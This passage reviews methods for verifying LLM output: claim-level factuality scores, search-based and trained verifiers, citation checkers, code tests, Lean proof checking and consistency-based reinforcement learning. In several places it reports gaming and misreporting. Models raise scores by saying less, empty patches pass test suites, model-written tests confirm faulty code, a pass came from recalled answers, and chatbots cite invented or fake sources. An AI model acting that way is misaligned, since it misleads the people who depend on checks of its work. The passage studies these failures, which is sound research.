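Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this procedure into a measure of how factual a model's writing is. The score of a response *y* is the share of its claims that a chosen source *C* supports:

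$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of claims in the response. The paragraph about White Mountain scores 6/7, or 0.86. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over all the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues call this "factual precision". It describes the text a generator writes, unlike a verifier's precision, which describes the answers the verifier accepts.

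FActScore evaluates individual claims instead of whole sentences because a sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

The formula assumes that it is always clear whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Under equal weighting, a wrong year of death lowers the score as much as naming the wrong winner of the battle. The score also does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less or declining difficult questions.

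In the original test, freelance annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. An automatic version that used retrieval and an LLM estimated these scores with an error of less than 2%. Its false accept rate could still be high, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in an overall score.

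Those systems are now obsolete, but FActScore is still in use. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 84 models, includes it among its hallucination benchmarks, along with two sets of questions from a later benchmark, LongFact. Recent models do very well on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 1% of the claims OpenAI's GPT-5 models make on LongFact are hallucinations, even without web access. This makes LongFact a poor test of how those models handle obscure subjects.

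### Finding and judging the evidence

FActScore uses one fixed source, while LongFact's verifier, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), searches the web. As Fan and colleagues describe it, an LLM takes one claim and writes a Google query. It reads the *snippets*, the short extracts on the results page, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

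The loop helps when the first search finds the wrong person. A query for "Frederick V death" might return pages about the Danish king of the same name. The next query can add "Bohemia", and the results should then give the right year of death.

All this reading is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) works out that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims. Comparing each claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 separate checks. MiniCheck is a small model trained to do only this job. It compares a sentence *c* with each document *D<sub>j</sub>*, gives 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, and keeps the highest result:

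$$\text{verdict}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

One supporting document is therefore enough. The model checks whole sentences, so the paragraph about White Mountain needs four rounds of checks instead of seven.

To produce training examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim that prove the fact only when read together. For the claim that Frederick died in 1632, the pair could be "Frederick died in the same month as the Battle of Lützen" and "The Battle of Lützen took place in November 1632". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences, which supports the claim, and another with one of them missing, which does not. Training on both documents teaches the small model to look for every piece of the evidence.

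The best version in the 2024 paper, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten datasets at 1/400 of the cost. Later results for a larger version are less favourable.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because models had become too good at the older tests. It contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. An LLM playing the user asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested has to cite a source for each factual statement. For every subject except programming, a verifier looks for the cited source, reads its full text where possible, and judges whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim.

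One model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the right paper and gave the correct details, but according to that paper, the answers to the questions must not change over time. A lookup that only confirmed that the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

The next table gives the percentage of claims that failed on the research questions. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many claims had a correct reference but failed because the source did not support them.

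| Model | Web search | Wrong reference | Claim unsupported by its source | Either failure | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |

A wrong reference can be an invented paper or a real one with wrong details. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its rate of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, web search mostly fixed the references, but the share of claims with a correct reference and unsupported content hardly changed.

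Fan and colleagues suggest that the type of source explains the difference between the models. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from a link. A model that has only a paper's title and a snippet can cite the paper correctly but must guess what the rest contains.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often add unsupported or contradictory statements even when the prompt contains relevant documents. A system that lets its generator search the web therefore still needs a verifier that compares the finished answer with the sources.

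The HalluHard rates measure whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true statement that cites the wrong paper counts as a failure. The rates are for models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Claims that lose their context

A false claim can pass a document check if splitting the text into separate claims changes its meaning. Suppose the LLM that splits the White Mountain paragraph turns its last sentence into "The king died in 1648". A search could then find a page about Christian IV of Denmark, who died in 1648. The verifier would correctly conclude that the page supports the claim, and the system would accept a false statement about Frederick.

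Such claims are common in the datasets used to test verifiers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 of these datasets and had an LLM read each statement without its document. They discarded about 42% of the examples, mainly because the statement was ambiguous or impossible to verify on its own. One statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" refers to.

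Splitting a sentence into claims can also lose the connection between two facts. "The company withdrew the drug because it caused strokes" might become "the company withdrew the drug" and "the drug caused strokes". If the company actually withdrew the drug because it sold badly, the original sentence is false, but both claims can still be true because neither includes the reason for the withdrawal.

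Sometimes the generator leaves out the context. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact on ten weeks of daily tests, found that several chatbots presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A Scottish government page would support the claim that prescriptions are free, although many patients in England pay for them. To catch this error, the verifier has to account for where the user lives as well as what the page states.

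### Passages the search misses

A search can miss the passage that would have exposed an error. Among PerplexityAI's mistakes, Min and colleagues found a claim that the film *Kick* brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for a debut director. A sentence in his Wikipedia article contained the same claim, but a table in the article correctly listed only one such award. A verifier that retrieved the sentence without the table would have accepted the claim.

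SAFE is prone to this problem because it reads only snippets. Fan and colleagues point out that it may accept a false claim because of an ambiguous phrase in a snippet, or reject a true one whose evidence is in a footnote or table. Their verifier opens web pages and PDFs, and after each search an LLM decides whether to run another. The verifier then passes the most relevant blocks of text, up to about 1,500 words, to the judge.

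Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims about research papers. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The HalluHard verifier agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time and SAFE 81.8%, a difference of about seven claims. These agreement rates combine false accepts with false rejections, so they do not show how many false claims either system accepted.

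Retrieving more passages reduces the chance of missing the right one, but gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. MiniCheck's rule accepts a claim if any one passage supports it. Suppose a verifier using this rule wrongly finds support for a false claim in 2% of irrelevant passages. If its mistakes are independent, the false accept rate is about 10% for five passages and 40% for 25. Real mistakes will often coincide, which makes the increase smaller.

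Obscure subjects are especially hard. In the 2023 test, PerplexityAI's FActScore fell by half between the best-known and the rarest people, even though the system could search. The lack of a supporting passage is also harder to interpret for a little-known person, because the claim may be false or nobody may have written about it.

### Wrong verdicts on the right passage

Even with the right passage, a verifier can misjudge what the passage entails. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a model's one-sentence summary of a radio discussion about airlines. According to the summary, some airlines blame bad weather and labor problems, which they say they cannot control, and experts reject both excuses. In the discussion, the expert rejected the labor excuse but accepted the weather one. The summary's other three claims are supported, which makes the false claim about weather easy to overlook.

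Researchers need correctly labeled examples to measure such mistakes, but many labels turn out to be wrong. Seo and colleagues filtered their data to 1,749 examples, each with a document, a statement and a human label. Four LLMs judged every statement. When at least one disagreed with the label, other LLM judges assessed its reasoning. The reasoning passed in 344 cases, which five of the paper's authors then examined.

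Only 68 of the 344 cases were clear mistakes by the LLM. In 117 the original label was wrong, and 159 were ambiguous. So at least 9.1% of the full set is ambiguous and at least 6.7% is mislabelled (6.6% in the paper's introduction).

In one ambiguous example, the document and the statement use different names for the same team, Manchester United and the Red Devils. A reader who doesn't know the nickname may not see that the document supports the statement. Other ambiguous examples depend on whether 1,000 is close enough to 1,000.3.

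Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the verifiers. The table shows the five that scored highest without worked examples in the prompt. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to supported and unsupported statements.

| Verifier | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
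| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 output | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 output | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck did well for its size but trailed on statements that require combining several facts. Worked examples in the prompt improved the scores of 11 of the 12 LLMs tested, and o1 with such examples scored highest.

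The corrections may make the LLMs look more accurate than they are. The procedure for finding bad labels was partly a consistency check, because Seo and colleagues inspected an example only if at least one of four LLMs had disagreed with its label. If all four made the same mistake as the original annotator, the wrong label stayed in the dataset. Seo and colleagues left those four LLMs out of the ranking, but the LLMs they did rank may make some of the same errors.

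### Sources that are wrong

A document check tests *faithfulness*, meaning agreement with a source, so it can go right at every step and still approve a false claim. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) describe a case where faithfulness and truth conflict in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave Llama 4 Scout data that put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013 and told it to use only that data. The model wrote 1620, which is true but unfaithful. If it had written 2013, the sentence would have been faithful but false, and a verifier checking it against the same data should have accepted it.

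Kochelka and colleagues took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and swapped names, dates and places to make false versions. Nine models turned both versions into sentences, and another LLM, Kimi K3, scored how faithful the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. The sentences based on false data scored only 0.05 lower. With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference was 0.18, but its scores agreed less well with human ratings.

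The models often failed to recognise the false data, but the largest models' sentences scored almost the same whether the models had classified the data as true (4.94) or false (4.92). A generator that works from a wrong document will therefore usually repeat the error, and a check against the same document will confirm it.

The study tested generators, but its LLM judges were checking sentences against documents. Compared with human annotators, Kimi K3 overrated sentences based on true data by 0.35 points and those based on false data by 0.16. This suggests that a judge's prior knowledge slightly influences its verdict, even when its only task is to compare a sentence with a source.

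Checking against a different document helps only if that document does not contain the same error. The sentence about Nadiadwala's awards was on Wikipedia, which developers commonly use to train models. A model could learn the error there, and a verifier could then count the same sentence as support. Wikipedia cited a news article that did not support the sentence, so a verifier that followed the citation could have caught the error.

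#### Altered evidence

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested how tampering with the evidence affects LLM fact-checkers. Shah used 190 claims in each of four languages, with articles by professional fact-checkers as evidence. An LLM first removed any sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then deleted sentences, replaced them with unrelated ones, or changed details in the sentences most relevant to the claim.

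Changing details in the evidence lowered scores the most. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% with intact English evidence, 55.8% when Shah deleted 40% of the most relevant sentences, and 22.1% when Shah instead made misleading changes to 40% of them. Changing 70% lowered the score to 16.8%.

These figures do not show that the model accepted the false claims. Nearly all the English claims were false, so the score is in effect the share that the model labelled "refuted". The model could also answer "supported", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", and the score does not distinguish among these. If an edit removed the contradiction between the article and the claim, "refuted" was no longer the right label based on the article.

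Another LLM, DeepSeek R1, rated how well Llama's explanations used the evidence and whether they showed bias. The rating fell from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, a much smaller drop than the one in accuracy. A verifier can reason quite well from a corrupted article and still reach the wrong verdict, so a good explanation doesn't prove that the evidence was sound.

Language also affected the scores. Even with intact evidence, Llama scored 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian. Translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.2% and 50.5%. Both models in the study were small and from 2024, and larger models may score higher.

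#### False articles on the open web

The open web already contains false sources that a search can find. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before it published its own articles on them. It tested three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. It does not report how many answers it collected, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

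One question was whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about Khan's policies, citing fake news articles as evidence. A verifier that compared the answer with those articles could have found that the articles supported the answer.

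Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said its own website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. In Full Fact's later ten-week, 22-question test, many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood in some of the more sensitive political questions. Some answers, however, presented outdated information as current.

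The first trial also shows how much the result of a document check depends on its timing. Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing each article. On some claims, including one about a fake photograph of an aircraft window, every chatbot that had been wrong now answered correctly. On others, some chatbots were still wrong. When a rumour is new, a search may find only articles that spread it, and a document check cannot reject the rumour until somebody has investigated it and published the result.

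## Checking by running, looking up or measuring

The wording of an answer cannot change the result of a direct check, such as running a program, searching a register or reading an instrument. A persuasive explanation can lead an LLM judge to accept a program that returns 40 when the right answer is 25, but the program will still return 40 when it is run.

Somebody still has to choose what to run, look up or measure, and a pass covers only that choice.

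| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code against tests | A program, some inputs and the expected outputs | Pass or fail for each test | The program gave the expected outputs on those inputs |
| Looking up a record | A name, title or number, and a database | A matching record, or none | The database holds a record that matches on the details compared |
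| Checking a formal proof | A statement and a proof, both in a formal language | Acceptance, or the step that fails | The formal statement follows from the system's axioms |
| Measuring an outcome | A prediction fixed in advance, and a measurement | The difference between them | The measured value matched the prediction on that occasion |

### Running code against tests

Suppose a function should return the median of a list, and an LLM writes one that sorts the list and returns the middle item. For the list 3, 1, 2 it returns 2, which is correct. For 4, 1, 3, 2 the median is 2.5, halfway between the two middle items, but the function returns 3. The function will pass any test suite that contains only lists of odd length, no matter how many lists are in it.

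Real test suites have gaps of this kind. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared LLM-written and human-written versions of 212 changes to open-source projects. GPT-4o's versions passed the projects' test suites most often, 124 times, but manual inspection showed that code that passed was not always correct. Some of the incorrect patches were empty, meaning the model had changed nothing. Unchanged code can still pass if no test covers the requested change.

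A *property-based test* covers more inputs by stating a rule that every output must obey and checking it on many generated inputs. For a sorting function, the rule could be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* applied LLM-written property-based tests to programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had already passed ordinary tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed. Some of those failures may come from mistakes in the new tests, since a model can also get the rule wrong.

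#### Tests that a model writes

When a model writes both the program and the tests, the computer runs the program, but the expected outputs come from the model, so in that respect the tests are a consistency check. For example, a model that takes the median to be the item in the middle may write a function that returns 3 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2 and a test that expects 3. The faulty function then passes, although the correct median is 2.5.

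*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this kind of agreement hides a fault. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers ran the problem sets' own tests and kept one faulty solution per task. They then asked the models for new tests and counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

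Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation, after seeing the faulty code, detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone detected 25%. All five models did worse after seeing the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points. Showing a model the code and asking it to reason step by step, or to question its own tests, did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote when questioning its own tests.

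In many cases, the tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests did. The weakness of the other tests is therefore probably in their expected outputs, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure this directly. Both detection rates are low partly because they excluded any program that failed more than half of the original tests and kept the one that failed the fewest, so the comparison between 14% and 25% is more informative than either figure alone.

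Model-written tests can also reject correct programs by inventing requirements. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) used 26 small Python tasks. One model wrote each function from a short request, and another wrote the tests. The second model was told to cover edge cases and given either the request alone or the full specification as well. The tests rejected 33% of correct programs when written without the specification and none when written with it. In one example, a test required "1h 0m 0s" for a duration that should appear as "1h". A system that repairs code until the tests pass would introduce an error in this case.

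The specification also helped the tests find real bugs. A tester given the specification as a plain paragraph caught 27 of 30 bugs, while one that planned its tests without it caught 2. Much of this gap arose because the short requests left out rules that the final, hidden tests enforced, so a tester without the specification had to guess them. On algorithmic problems with complete descriptions, the specification made no difference.

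A small pilot in 2026 suggests that an LLM that avoids inventing requirements may also miss real ones. The LLM wrote executable checks from a software requirement without seeing the program. In one case, its ordinary checks were valid 75% of the time and covered two useful kinds of behaviour. When the instructions encouraged exploration, only 30% of the checks were valid, but they covered nine kinds. A more structured prompt produced only valid checks, but they all covered the same kind of behaviour. These figures are preliminary because the pilot covered only two families of bugs. A developer could still use the broader set by discarding every check that the specification does not support.

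It is unclear how much agents gain from writing their own tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Each model wrote tests about as often on the problems it solved as on those it failed. GPT-5.2 wrote almost none and performed about as well as the top agents. The tests may still have helped, since an agent may write more of them when a problem is hard.

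#### Tests that reject correct programs

The human-written tests in SWE-bench Verified also have faults. The benchmark contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. Its version must then pass hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. Before the benchmark's release in 2024, three software engineers reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

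In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each one. According to the article's summary, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, but the detailed account also counts flawed problem descriptions in that figure.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. One problem asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description. A working solution that uses another name fails at the import, before its behavior is tested.

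In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not request. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, and a problem with unfair tests is more likely to end up in such a group. The 59.4% rate therefore can't be applied to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the audit gives no rate for the other 362 problems.

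A model can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The pass showed that the program met the tests, but not that the model could have solved the problem from the description.

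### Looking up a record

To look up a reference, a program extracts the title, authors and other details, searches one or more databases, and compares the closest record with the reference. A match shows that the database has such a record. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the work may be missing from the database or the program may have misread its title.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, where they looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. A first search by title matched 95.1%. They removed entries that were not academic works, extracted the faulty titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched for those in Google Scholar.

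Some real works still had no match, as was the case before LLMs came into wide use. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier unmatched rate as normal error and counted only the increase above it. They estimate that four large collections gained 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025, assuming the trend to August continued for the rest of the year. This method cannot show whether a particular reference is fake.

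One of their rules also relied on agreement among papers. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. An invented title could therefore pass if several authors had copied it.

Someone checking a single paper needs a verdict on each reference. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools on 104 references. Of these, 33 had problems such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or no traceable source. The table shows each tool's true accept rate *T*, false accept rate *F* and precision, calculated from their counts. A tool that accepted every reference would have a precision of 0.68.

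| Tool | *T* | *F* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| CheckIfExist | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Hallucinator | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| HalRef | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

RefChecker missed only one of the 33 bad references, but it flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalRef accepted bad references slightly more often than good ones, so its approval was no evidence that a reference was good. The test was small, and 26 of the bad references came from one document. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to faulty extraction from PDFs and gaps in the databases, and recommend checking flagged references by hand.

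A reference can also exist without supporting the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found that only 0.7% of 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents led to no paper. Of the rest, 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper according to one LLM judge, and 10.6% according to another. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. Invented sources are more common elsewhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of web addresses were made up.

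Charlotin's database of court cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones in *Mata v. Avianca*.

### Checking a formal proof

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which makes every definition and step explicit. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from Lean's axioms and from results already proved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, counts a problem as solved only if the kernel accepts the proof and the proof contains no placeholder for a missing step.

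Checking proofs in Lean can find errors that several AI reviewers miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a project in which several independent AI reviews overlooked gaps in two arguments. The author then asked GPT-5.6-Sol to write the paper's proofs in Lean. On the second day, the work of satisfying Lean's kernel exposed the gaps, and the model repaired them. This is only one project, but the reviewers that missed the gaps in prose were the same kind of system as the model that found them.

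The kernel checks only the formal proof, not any informal version of it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how ChatGPT drafted an argument that needed a mapping to send different items to different places, but the mapping in the draft did not. Aristotle, an automated theorem prover, replaced it with one that worked and completed a valid Lean proof. The mathematicians found the gap in the draft only afterwards, and had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to see what had happened.

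The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended question. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that did not. Sometimes the original wording is incomplete or vague. Attempts to formalize one of Paul Erdős's questions, about whether a certain expression has a property for infinitely many numbers, showed that the question needed several extra conditions. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes another case, in which Aristotle proved one version of a vaguely worded problem, and at first nobody was sure that Erdős had intended that version.

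Trying to prove a statement can expose errors in it. If a program quickly disproves an easy special case that mathematicians know to be true, a definition is probably wrong. *Formal Conjectures* regularly uses automated provers to try to prove and disprove its statements, and the results mostly reveal mistranslations.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, measured how much a bad statement can inflate a score. On a benchmark of 488 competition problems, one model translated each problem into Lean and another tried to prove it. With the best pair of models on the test half, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but only 49.2% had a proof that matched the original problem. The benchmark caused much of this gap, because many of its statements were wrong or too easy. After corrections, the share of problems with a matching proof rose to 69.7%.

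Automatic judges do not reliably catch mistranslations. One judge uses a consistency check, in which an LLM translates the formal statement back into English and compares it with the original. When a system called Herald had up to 128 attempts per problem, this judge approved 97.5% of its translations, while human reviewers approved 62.7%. With a single attempt, the judge approved fewer than the reviewers did (49.6% against 55.3%). Much of the inflation may therefore come from giving Herald so many chances to produce something the judge would accept.

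#### Testing a translation on concrete cases

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, IJCAI 2025) presents a more demanding test of translations, called *semantic self-verification*. An LLM translates a puzzle into logical conditions, and a program called Z3 works out what follows from them.

One of their puzzles concerns technicians who repair radios, televisions and video recorders. Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. If *R*(*x*, *m*) means that person *x* repairs machine type *m*, the correct translation is

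$$\forall m\ \neg\big(R(\text{Stacy},m)\wedge R(\text{Yolanda},m)\big)$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every". An LLM may instead write ∃, which means "for at least one". The condition then requires only that there is at least one type of machine they do not both repair. Z3 would reason correctly from this condition but could still reach the wrong answer to the puzzle.

To catch such errors, the LLM writes two concrete cases for each condition, one that obeys it and one that breaks it. Z3 then checks each case against the translated condition, which must allow the first and rule out the second.

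| Concrete case | Required result | With "for at least one" | With "for every" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

The second case exposes the wrong translation. The system can give the LLM the failed case as a hint for repairing the condition. It marks an answer as verified only when all the conditions pass.

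With GPT-4, the method verified between 21.7% and 75.2% of the answers on five sets of logic problems. After Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected mistakes in the answer keys, every verified answer was right. The lowest share was for law school admission questions, where the method verified 50 of 230 answers. With no errors in only 50 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The system answered 71.3% of these questions correctly, so it verified only about three in ten of its right answers.

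Z3's calculations are exact, but the concrete cases come from the same LLM as the translation, so this step is still a consistency check. Raza and Milic-Frayling acknowledge they have no independent way to tell whether a translation is correct. They expect the check to work because a concrete case is simpler to write than a general rule. When they used the weaker GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed. In one, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the condition and the test case. In another, it treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and neither test case distinguished them.

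### Comparing a prediction with an outcome

Suppose a model predicts that a battery will run a lamp for 9 to 11 hours. Someone charges the battery and times the lamp, which goes out after 10.2 hours. The prediction passes for that battery and lamp under those conditions, within the accuracy of the clock. The test does not show how long the next battery will last or whether the same one will do as well in the cold. The prediction has to name a quantity and a range beforehand, because a claim that the battery will "last a long time" could fit almost any result.

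A single outcome says little about a probability. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain is compatible with a dry day, so a fair check needs many forecasts. The *Brier score* is a common way to summarise them:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a model gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight, the score is 0.16. If it rains on three, the score is 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%.

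An accurate prediction can also come with a wrong explanation. A model might predict that new traffic lights will reduce the accidents at a junction from twelve a year to eight. Even if there are eight accidents the next year, the lights may have done nothing, because drivers may have avoided the junction during roadworks.

### Claims that no available check settles

Whether the traffic lights caused the fall in accidents depends on how many accidents there would have been without them, which nobody can count. A city could install lights at randomly chosen junctions and compare those junctions with the rest. That would estimate the average effect of such lights, but it would not show whether they caused the fall at this junction in that year. The cause of a war or a recession is even harder to establish, because nobody can repeat the event.

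Other claims lack a record to search. The absence of *Varghese* from the court's docket was strong evidence because a real case would have been there. If a model generates the claim that two ministers made a secret agreement at a private dinner, an archive search may find nothing whether or not the claim is true. A verifier would reject true claims about badly recorded events if it treated every failed search as a refutation, but it would accept invented claims if it ignored failed searches altogether.

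OpenBioRQ contains 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions, including whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. Jeong grades the answers against a checklist. For the Alzheimer's question, an answer must say that no such treatment has entered a trial for the disease, and must not claim that one works. A search of trial registers can check the first point, but only a trial could show whether a treatment works.

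An LLM writes these checklists and other LLMs apply them. Fixed checklists raised the correlation between two LLM judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. This correlation measures agreement between models, and Jeong has left the comparison with human experts for later work.

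## Training a model on consistency instead of correct answers

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers a question several times and a verifier gives each answer a reward. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make rewarded answers more likely. The rewards usually come from an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. Developers who have none of these sometimes reward answers that are consistent with the model's other answers.

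A false accept does more damage in training than in a check on finished answers, which leaves the generator unchanged. When training rewards a false answer, the generator becomes more likely to repeat it, and the next set of samples will agree on it more strongly.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves but without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer, *ŷ*, serves as the label. A response with final answer *y<sub>i</sub>* then earns

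$$R(y_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i = \hat{y}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.45, the right answer with probability 0.35, and many other answers with a combined probability of 0.20. In a vote among 64 samples, the wrong answer wins about 80% of the time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens when training continues. They assume a common training objective that rewards the model but penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the majority answer has probability *p* and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal response to one round of rewards is

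$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. The table applies the formula to the example, with a multiplier of 2 and the wrong answer winning every vote. The last two columns show what happens if the reward comes from an answer key instead.

| Rounds | Wrong answer, majority reward | Right answer, majority reward | Wrong answer, answer key | Right answer, answer key |
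|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if it stays the majority answer and each step makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result, and neither proof depends on whether the answer is true.

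### Gains on unlabelled questions

Despite this, Zuo and colleagues report large gains. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training on each benchmark. AMC is another American school maths competition.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
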